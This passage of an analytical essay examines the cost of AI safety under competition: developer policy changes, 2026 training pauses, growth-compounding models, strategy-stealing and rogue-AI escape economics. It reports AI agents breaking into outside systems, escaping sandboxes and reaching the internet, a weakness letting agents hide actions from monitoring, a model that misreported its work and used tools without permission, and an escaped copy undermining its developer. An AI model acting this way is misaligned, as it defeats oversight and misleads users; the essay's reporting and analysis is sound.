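An early example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched in 2022 and attracted fewer users than the less restricted Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. But safeguards weren't the only difference, as Leike noted in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. For example, anyone could download Stable Diffusion and run it for free, while OpenAI charged for images and at first made people join a waiting list. A free program would probably have spread quickly even with DALL·E 2's safeguards.

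OpenAI dropped the waiting list in September 2022, about five weeks after Stable Diffusion's public release, and credited the change to improvements in its safety systems. Competition may well have hurried the decision, but the timing doesn't prove it. Leike also points out that even without rivals, companies would have reason to avoid safety methods that weaken or delay a product, because customers value a weaker product less and every day of delay loses sales. A company that relaxes a safeguard may therefore be trying to earn more rather than responding to a competitor.

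### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Competition has had a clearer effect on companies' written policies. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities it tests for and the safeguards those abilities require. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it would still keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

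The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks, because small increases from several developers can add up. Suppose a rival's unprotected model has already created a 10% chance of disaster, and relaxing OpenAI's safeguards would raise this to 10.5%. OpenAI could fairly call that a small increase, but if five developers each added half a percentage point for the same reason, the chance would reach 12.5%.

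Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the revision came shortly after reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. A shorter review reduces the delay that safety work adds, though it may also mean the company has learned to test faster.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped a commitment to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that earlier versions committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace,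 and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

This is very close to Christiano's argument that nobody can use an uncompetitive method alone. The company now separates what it plans to do whatever happens from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following unilaterally. An appendix describes when it would still delay a "highly capable" model, meaning roughly one that could squeeze two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into a single year:

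| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a significant lead | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| Every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, has strong safety measures | Match or exceed them overall, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
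| A careless competitor is level with Anthropic | No commitment to delay |

The last row follows from what the appendix omits, and it is the situation that worries Christiano. Anthropic will give up some of a lead for safety and accept a safety burden that its rivals also accept, but it no longer promises to accept one alone.

The change is good evidence that a developer known for caution expects competition to make caution too costly, but not that competition had already done so, because Anthropic says that this situation "has not yet arisen". Rivals will apparently copy a safety measure if it is cheap enough. Announcing the new policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that, acting alone, it had introduced its stricter protections against chemical and biological weapons at a reasonable cost. Some competitors then added similar filters. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also adopted broadly similar safety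 policies within months of Anthropic's first one in 2023.

There were also reasons for the change other than competition. Anthropic found that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. It also cited a political climate hostile to regulation. Some of the protections it had envisaged were beyond the power of any company, even one with no competitors. The research organisation RAND had concluded that the highest standard of security against model theft was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

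The old pledge was also less firm than many people believed. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that earlier versions already warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Abandoning the pledge therefore removed less protection than it seemed to. The warning also meant that nobody could have relied on the pledge when a careless rival was close behind, which is when it would have mattered most.

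Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026, and the July version still has an appendix on competitors. By contrast, OpenAI announced in August that it would rewrite its rules as part of a general tightening of standards, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### OpenAI's pauses

By then OpenAI had slowed its own work. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, it immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on jobs that could execute code. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, while it strengthened and tested its research environments.

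Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported on 26 August that some smaller training runs had resumed but that the largest planned one was still on hold. OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not quantify either.

Despite the improvements, a research model used a configuration error in September to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. OpenAI said it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

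During this second pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in software the company used, escaped their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, blocked internet access and resumed training on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days by the company's own count, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

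OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, about three weeks after it happened. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had also found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't checked the fixes.

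Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into the second pause. But OpenAI's customers could still use its existing models, so the pause gave them little immediate reason to switch.

OpenAI gave up more when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the company had aimed for an October launch. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest than its immediate predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to push ahead without asking the user's permission, sometimes with outside tools that might be unsafe.

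Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) describes the decision as a delay, but Zeff says OpenAI scrapped the release and turned to improving the safety of later models, which it expected to be even more capable.

A reckless company might have released GPT-6.1 Astra, since the model had a real commercial advantage. But its faults would also have made it a worse product, because businesses don't want an agent that uses outside services without permission and then misreports what it did. Withholding the model was therefore partly ordinary quality control, which even a developer with no interest in catastrophic risk might have done. The developer would also lose fairly little by withholding it if a better model arrived a few months later.

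### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic reports a longer delay. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post highly critical of the company, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. He thought the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result.

If Anthropic used Mythos internally during those months, it lost sales without losing much research progress. It could still have fallen behind commercially, and Amodei says the company has given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead many times. Outsiders can't easily check such claims because they would need to know how much Anthropic would have earned by releasing the model earlier.

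On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Postponing pretraining can delay every later stage of training. He said the company would use the time to improve the model's alignment and its protection against theft, and that no particular incident had caused the delay.

*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic would move more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable or efficient to work such as alignment. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better protection against misuse. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as saying that such setbacks had led to "costly delays".

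Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model in research on more capable successors, except for safety work. A company that only withholds a model from customers can still use it to strengthen its own position, but this wait temporarily gives up some of that advantage. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presented all these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

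Google, meanwhile, launched four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a blog post hostile to Amodei's proposals. Google claimed that the last of them ranked first on an index of coding agents. Google must have begun work on these models before Anthropic announced its delay, so they weren't a response to it. But Anthropic's restraint didn't stop Google from releasing them, much as Gan's model predicts for a small slowdown by a single laboratory.

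Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, so outsiders cannot confirm that pretraining was late. The author still believes the company changed its schedule, because it had told prospective investors in an October document that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month, and a false statement there would have carried legal risk. He also notes that the company had already released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the products that would earn money that quarter, on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

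How much the delay mattered also depends on how fast Anthropic was moving. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as quickly as a year earlier. If it stopped completely for six weeks in a 26-week period and worked at double speed for the other 20, it would still make as much progress as in 40 weeks at its old speed. The real delay affected only one stage of development, so Anthropic probably lost less progress than it would have in a complete six-week stop.

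### Whether the delays were expensive

The median model stays at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index for about seven weeks, which gives a rough scale for the delays:

| Delay | Length | Share of seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's second pause, September 2026 | 11 days | 22% |
| OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning, summer 2026 | 2 weeks | 29% |
| Anthropic's postponed pretraining, November 2026 | At least 6 weeks | At least 86% |
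| Anthropic's hold on Mythos, February to June 2026 | About 4 months | About 250% |

A two-week pause in training doesn't necessarily delay a company's next model by two weeks. The delay may be shorter if the company uses more computing power afterwards, or longer if the pause disrupts work that depended on the results. The comparison still suggests that OpenAI's pauses were minor and that Anthropic's delays were long enough for a competitor to overtake it, if it was in first place.

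Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors didn't seem worried. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of his announcement, though Tech Trenches points out that a change in MSCI's stock indexes forced some funds to buy the shares that day, so it's impossible to tell how much of the rise was a reaction to the essay. Anthropic had also just raised $81 billion by selling shares, and a poorer company might have found the wait harder.

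It is too early to tell whether either company lost customers because of any of this. Most of the delayed work involved models that customers had never been able to use, so lost sales might not appear until a rival releases a better model. A one-day rise in the share price is very weak evidence either way.

One could conclude from the 2026 cases that developers make sacrifices for safety once they can see the danger. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists incidents between July and September in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. After that, managers no longer had to rely on theoretical arguments that an AI system might exceed its instructions.

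A more cynical explanation, which doesn't fit every case well, is that short pauses after embarrassing incidents are an easy way to calm governments and the public. OpenAI announced that it was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives met President Trump to discuss safety. But Anthropic began holding back Mythos months before the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra in its own tests. If OpenAI had released the model quietly, the public might not have learned of the faults until something went wrong.

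Some researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic feared that commercial interests and competition would influence which models their companies released, according to Inc. Russia's summary of an Axios investigation in November. Anthropic replied that it was prepared to slow or delay releases even at a commercial loss. It added that withholding a model from the public doesn't make it safe, because the model can still cause harm when the company uses it internally.

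The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes a similarly mixed view in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, and sometimes doesn't. He also says Anthropic and OpenAI haven't given their outside evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

These cases count against the most pessimistic version of the selection argument, in which evenly matched developers refuse any disadvantage that their rivals avoid. OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted delays without waiting for Google to do the same. Anthropic probably did more than its policy required, since it had no clear evidence of a large lead and no guarantee that its rivals would be equally careful.

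The argument about lasting losses has hardly been tested, because by early December 2026 no frontier developer had accepted a prolonged loss of market position for the sake of safety. Amodei says Anthropic will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. If it waited another six months while Google kept releasing better models, that would be far stronger evidence that a company will accept a serious competitive loss for safety.

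## One-time and recurring costs, and how losses compound

The six-week delay will set Anthropic back much less if it happens once than if it becomes routine. Suppose Anthropic needs 26 weeks to produce each generation of models. A single delay leaves it six weeks behind a rival that never waits. If it waits six weeks before every generation, each one takes 32 weeks, so it progresses about 19% more slowly and is 60 weeks behind after ten generations.

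### A constant gap and a widening one

A developer can use its capacity, meaning its computing power, money and automated researchers, to acquire more of all three. If capacity doubles every d months, it will be 2^(t/d) times as large after t months.

Suppose two developers start with equal capacity and grow at the same speed, but one of them stops for L months to work on safety. When it resumes, it follows the same path as its rival, L months later. The rival therefore stays ahead by a factor of:

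ratio = 2^(L/d)

The same formula gives the size of a lead. It doesn't include the time since the delay, so the ratio never changes.

Now suppose the careful developer never stops, but a recurring cost reduces its growth rate by a fraction r. After t months, the rival is ahead by:

ratio = 2^(r × t/d)

This ratio keeps rising as long as both developers keep growing. In the table below, capacity doubles every four months, and the careful developer either grows 10% more slowly or stops once for three months. Its share is its fraction of the two developers' combined capacity.

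| Time | Rival's advantage, 10% slower growth | Careful developer's share | Rival's advantage, one three-month delay | Careful developer's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.23 times | 45% | 1.68 times | 37% |
| 2.5 years | 1.68 times | 37% | 1.68 times | 37% |
| 3 years | 1.87 times | 35% | 1.68 times | 37% |
| 10 years | 8 times | 11% | 1.68 times | 37% |

After two and a half years, or L/r months in general, slower growth sets a developer back more than stopping once would. A developer that expects the race to end within a year should therefore prefer slower growth, while one that expects it to last ten years should prefer to stop once.

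A recurring cost widens the gap only if it reduces growth. If a company pays for safety with money it would otherwise have given to shareholders, the shareholders get less every year but the company grows as fast as before. If it would otherwise have spent the money on computing power for its next model, the company grows more slowly.

### What changes when growth slows or speeds up

The assumed four-month doubling time makes capacity grow eightfold every year and about a billionfold in ten years, so the ten-year figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not a forecast.

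Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) says that countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. It estimates that physical capital, such as factories and machines, might double about once a year after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any work a human can. The doubling time makes an enormous difference to the gap after ten years:

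| Doubling time | Rival's advantage, 10% slower growth | Rival's advantage, one three-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 times | 1.68 times |
| 1 year | 2 times | 1.19 times |
| 30 years | 1.02 times | 1.006 times |

The recurring loss still overtakes the loss from the delay after two and a half years in every row, but neither would matter much with a 30-year doubling time.

Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) includes two forecasts from 2023 in which AI adds 1.5 and 2.8 percentage points to annual growth. Even with the higher figure, an economy now growing at 2.3% would take about 14 years to double, and a rival would be only 5% ahead after ten years. But these figures are for whole economies, and the capacity of a few frontier developers could grow much faster.

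Growth could also keep accelerating. Once AI and robots can do all the work, an economy can use its output to build more workers, which produce more output. Forethought models this with the equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is output at the start and k is a constant. Output would become infinite after T = 1/(kY₀) years, so the equation can hold only until growth reaches some physical limit. Before then, a developer that follows the same path L years late is behind by:

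ratio = 1 + L / (T − t)

If T is ten years, a three-month delay leaves the rival 1.03 times as far along at the start, 1.25 times after nine years, and twice after nine years and nine months. A one-time delay is therefore a fixed loss only if growth is steady, and the gap can widen if growth accelerates.

A limit on growth could let a slower developer catch up with a faster one. If the faster developer reaches the limit after ten years, a developer growing 10% more slowly reaches it about 13 months later. Forethought warns, however, that a leader could make its advantage permanent by claiming unowned resources, especially in space, before the other catches up.

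Copying could also limit the losses. If a careful developer can always copy what its rival knew a year ago, a recurring tax can do no more harm than a one-year delay. If capacity doubles every four months, the rival's advantage is then at most eightfold. Forethought thinks copying is a fairly convincing reason to doubt that one country could outgrow all the others. A commenter on the forum version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* objected that leaks and spying happen at human speed, even if the leader is progressing 100 times faster than normal. If capacity doubled every month, a developer one year behind would have less than a four-thousandth of the leader's capacity.

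### Overhead that shrinks towards zero

Christiano's standard allows the cost of alignment to keep rising, as long as its share of total resources falls towards zero. For example, if alignment costs $10 million of a $100 million budget, then $100 million of a $10 billion budget, and then $1 billion of a $1 trillion budget, its share falls from 10% to 1% to 0.1%.

The compounding calculation supports this criterion. A developer that permanently grows 10% more slowly loses 1.2 months of progress every year. But if the reduction starts at 10% and steadily halves each year, the total loss never exceeds about 1.7 months, so a recurring tax that shrinks quickly is no worse than a short delay. With a four-month doubling time, the rival can never get more than 1.35 times ahead.

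The share must approach zero quickly enough to keep the total loss bounded. If the reduction in growth is 10% at first, 5% after one year, 3.3% after two and 1% after nine, the total loss is only about three months after ten years, but it will keep increasing without limit.

Whether an alignment method can meet the criterion depends on the problem it solves. *Safety tax functions* distinguishes "once-and-done" problems from "ongoing" ones. Fire resistance is a once-and-done problem, because builders who know how to make fire-resistant materials can use them in much larger buildings without solving the problem again. Computer security is ongoing, because every change to the underlying technology gives attackers new openings. Many problems are a mixture of the two. If a solution costs $1 billion to discover and 1% of the budget to apply, it takes 11% of a $10 billion budget but only 1.1% of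 a $1 trillion budget.

Even if safety eventually takes only a small share of the budget, developers may still fail to meet its requirements, because the required share could peak earlier. If safety takes 2% of the budget now and 3% in the end, but 30% for two years in between, developers who refuse to spend more than 10% will fail during those two years. The author expects the peak to come when AI is mildly or moderately superintelligent.

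Christiano recognises that ongoing alignment research could be acceptable if it stayed small compared with the research that makes AI more capable. But he thinks people can easily be too optimistic in advance, both about this and about the size of the alignment tax.

*What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) offers a theory of what determines the tax in a given model. It treats safety and capability as directions in the space of the model's internal signals. The tax rate is the squared length of the part of the safety direction that lies among the capability directions. The tax is zero if safety is at right angles to them and 25% if the angle is 60 degrees. In this theory, a performance tax would disappear in larger models only if the safety and capability directions became almost perpendicular. The result assumes that models represent safety and capability linearly.

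### Losses that pass to the next generation

Leike warned in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that performance taxes can compound from one generation of models to the next. In his example, a 1,000% tax raised the cost of alignment research from 1% to 11% of a new model's development budget. If the tax doubled with each generation, the research would cost 21% of the budget for the next model, then 41%, 81% and 161%.

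Even a constant tax can compound if each model helps build its successor. Suppose safeguards make every model 10% less productive, and a less productive model builds a proportionately weaker successor, which then has safeguards of its own. After n generations, the aligned model's capability as a share of its unaligned rival's is:

share = (1 − 0.1)ⁿ

This comes to 59% after five generations and 35% after ten. The losses don't compound if the developer can make up for the lost work, for example by running more copies of the model, because the newest model would then have only its own 10% tax. A tax that is minor in a product can therefore be serious in a system that does research on its successors.

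### Which costs recur

Real alignment costs fall into several groups:

| Cost | How often the developer pays it | Effect on the gap with a steadily growing rival |
|---|---|---|
| Discovering an alignment method | Once, if the method keeps working | Constant, and smaller if others share the cost |
| A single delay | Once | Constant |
| A delay before every model | Every generation | Widens |
| Extra computing for each answer | Continuously | Widens if it reduces investment, otherwise constant |
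| Human approval of decisions | Continuously | Widens, and faster as AI speeds up |

The same work can belong in more than one row. If a discovery stops working when models change, the research becomes a recurring expense. A company that calls each delay an exception may still end up delaying every model.

A developer can reduce the extra computing by using compute-intensive safeguards only where they matter most. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* suggests reserving specialised, very safe agents for the less than 1% of tasks that could lead to a catastrophe. If 1% of tasks use ten times the usual computing, average use rises by only 9%, and if 0.1% do, it rises by 0.9%. But someone has to identify the dangerous tasks beforehand, and a system with harmful goals would try to cause harm through a task that looked routine.

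Human approval is the hardest of these costs to shrink. Suppose an AI system works on a project for nine days, and a person then takes one day to check the result. The check adds 11% to the time. If the AI becomes eight times faster in a year, its part takes just over one day, and the check adds 89%. After another year at the same pace, the AI needs less than four hours, and the check adds more than 700%. The overhead grows as a share of the total as the system becomes more powerful, which is the opposite of Christiano's criterion.

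Approval can also rule some things out completely. In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Christiano imagined an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and gives a reason that no person can follow. People could take the risk of approving the design. If they always refuse such proposals, they permanently give up many of the things their AI could do, however quickly they decide.

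### Whether aligned AI can preserve human influence

Even with an alignment method that had no tax, humans could lose influence if unaligned AI had better strategies. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) considers the possibility that unaligned AI would not have better strategies.

The name comes from game theory. In some symmetrical games, the second player can't have a guaranteed way to win, because the first player could use the same strategy. In Christiano's version, whatever an unaligned AI could do to gain long-term influence, a group of humans with similar resources could do something equivalent and gain about as much. He means flexible influence, such as money or political power, which its owners can later use for whatever they want. If humans with aligned AI start with 99% of the world's resources, they should therefore keep about 99% of the influence.

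An alignment tax weakens this result. If the unaligned AI's capacity doubles every four months and the humans' capacity grows 10% more slowly, the humans' share falls from 99% to 50% in about 22 years. That is much slower than the decline from an equal start, and might give them time to find a method that slows growth less. But they couldn't match the unaligned AI's strategy indefinitely.

Christiano presents the assumption as a premise for argument, and making it true as a possible research goal, without claiming that it is true. He worries that people will give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time, even if others know how to build an aligned one. People may also care less about the distant future than an unaligned AI does, which he thinks could give the AI a one-time advantage without changing the competition after that. The computer engineer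 Wei Dai replied that even a one-time advantage could deprive humanity of much of the future's potential value.

Wei Dai also argued that following human wishes conflicts with competing successfully over the long term. People make mistakes, and they may not understand a complicated strategy well enough to ask their AI to copy it. An AI that follows their mistaken instructions will compete less well than one that doesn't.

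Christiano answered that instead of telling the AI to start a car company, a person could ask it to make money and ensure that they keep control of the company and its profits. The AI could then use everything it knew about doing this, including anything an unaligned AI would know. Wei Dai suspected that Christiano was assuming narrow instructions when he argued that the system was safe, and much broader ones when he argued that it could compete. Christiano replied that the narrow methods are for training the AI, and that the finished system would act on what people would want after thinking carefully. This answer is coherent, but it requires the AI to predict those wishes accurately, which is a large part of the alignment problem.

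*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* starts by observing that humanity currently has all the power. For AI systems to end up with all of it, humans must first make a mistake and give some up in a way they can't reverse. Losing control of a powerful model could be such a mistake.

### What a rogue AI would take with it

An escaped AI would seem to start with a tiny share of the world's resources. *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property* (Xu and Shulman, 2021) describes a scenario in which a company called Alpha spends $1 trillion to build an AGI called Alice, and a copy escapes. The copy pays no alignment tax, but Alpha has between 100 and a million times as many resources. If the copy's resources doubled every four months and Alpha's growth rate were 10% lower, the copy would need 22 to 66 years to catch up.

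Xu and Shulman compare the copy to an employee with $100 million who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund. If the employee's wealth doubles every year relative to the fund's, catching up takes 13 years. A reader pointed out that it would take far longer with only ordinary investment returns. If the employee earned 10% a year and the fund earned 5%, it would take about 198 years (the reader's figure, 189, is slightly too low).

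But the employee also knows the fund's trading strategies, which other funds would pay for. Xu and Shulman think this knowledge might be worth closer to 10% of the fund than to 0.01%. Similarly, the escaped copy of Alice contains the parameters that Alpha spent $1 trillion to produce and could sell them to a competitor, Beta.

They estimate what Beta would pay as follows:

1. A monopoly on Alice's services is worth one to three times the training cost, or $1–3 trillion.
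2. Competition between Alpha and Beta halves the total profit, to $0.5–1.5 trillion.
3. Beta expects to get 10–50% of the market.

These figures give a price of $50 billion to $750 billion. Xu and Shulman put the upper end at $1.5 trillion, which seems to leave out the halving of profits. Another reader thought price competition would cut profits by much more than half, and Xu agreed that in theory it could, because an extra copy of software costs so little to produce.

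The argument doesn't depend on the exact price. If investors expect AGI to do most of the world's work, they will spend a substantial part of the world's wealth on building it, and a leading model's parameters will be correspondingly valuable. In the calculation above, a rogue AI that starts with a tenth of Alpha's resources would catch up in about 11 years, compared with 44 years if it starts with a ten-thousandth. The resources it starts with can therefore matter more than its freedom from the alignment tax, so preventing theft and escape is a valuable way to protect a careful developer.

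Donald Hobson, commenting on the essay, thought the comparison was misleading because an AI could steal resources or trick their owners into using them for its benefit. Kokotajlo agreed, and added that the copy still inside Alpha might refuse to cooperate or secretly undermine the company. He compared this to the conquests of Cortés and Pizarro, who defeated societies that far outnumbered them. These objections are strongest if the AI is much more capable than its opponents. If many companies already have systems almost as good, as Christiano expects, others will have taken the easiest opportunities by the time a model escapes.

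### Whether a smaller share means disaster

A developer can fall behind a rival and still be much better off than before. Suppose the two start with equal capacity, and the rival's doubles every year while the careful developer's grows 10% more slowly, doubling nine times in ten years. After those ten years the careful developer has only a third of the combined total, but 512 times as much as it started with. Being overtaken is hardly a catastrophe if nobody can take that capacity away.

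Christiano makes a similar point in his interview with 80,000 Hours. If property were really secure, he says, people who worried about AI could keep their land and resources and develop the technology slowly, however fast others moved. He says competitive pressure is, in some sense, the only reason there is a problem. But he then guesses that the problem would still be perhaps a third as large without it, because people would still want to be richer next year and some would use AI before it was safe.

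He doesn't think property is secure enough for people to opt out. One danger is violence. Another is that most resources don't belong to anyone yet, and whoever develops technology faster will claim more of them. A country ten years ahead would probably expand into space first. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a careful country could keep everything it owned and still end up with a negligible share of what was available. It would lose influence over the future, but it wouldn't go extinct and might be very prosperous.

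Secure property would also do little for people who don't own much. The essay *Malthusian competition not as bad as it seems* argues that highly competitive AI will make humans richer as long as others respect their property, because there will always be something worth paying humans to do. A reader replied with an example in which a man can turn a unit of raw material into one paperclip or two staples, while an AI can turn it into three of either and is cheap to build and run. Anyone with raw material will give it to the AI, so a man who owns only his labour will starve unless someone supports him. The author agreed that trade produces losers as well as winners, and suggested a basic income for the losers.

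A more serious difficulty is that property rights depend on people willing and able to enforce them. If AI systems run the police, the courts and the armed forces, a human's legal title to a data centre is only as secure as those systems make it. The rich man in Christiano's image, whose subordinates ignore his orders, still owns his property on paper. In his interview with AXRP (2021), Christiano guessed that the alignment problem makes the future 10–20% worse in expectation, but that a certain and complete failure to align AI would destroy close to 100% of the future's value. He evidently doesn't expect property law to preserve much of that value.

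Unaligned AI systems might have selfish reasons to respect human property. They may want protection from one another, and an AI that helped seize all human property might expect its own to be seized next. *AI Rights for Human Safety* proposes giving AI systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue, so that they would gain more from trading with humans than from fighting them. This could work while humans have something to offer that the systems can't easily produce or take. It becomes less reliable as the systems grow more powerful relative to humans, since they could protect one another's property without protecting humans' property.

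The consequences of falling behind therefore depend on how large the gap is and who is ahead. If the rival is a company whose unsafe AI happens to stay under control, existing laws may protect the slower developer well enough. If the rival's AI is pursuing its own aims, a developer with a third of the combined capacity can probably inflict heavy losses on an attacker, but one with a hundredth probably can't. If capacity doubles every four months, a developer that starts level with its rival but permanently grows 10% more slowly would fall to a third of the combined capacity in a little over three years, and to a hundredth in 22 years.
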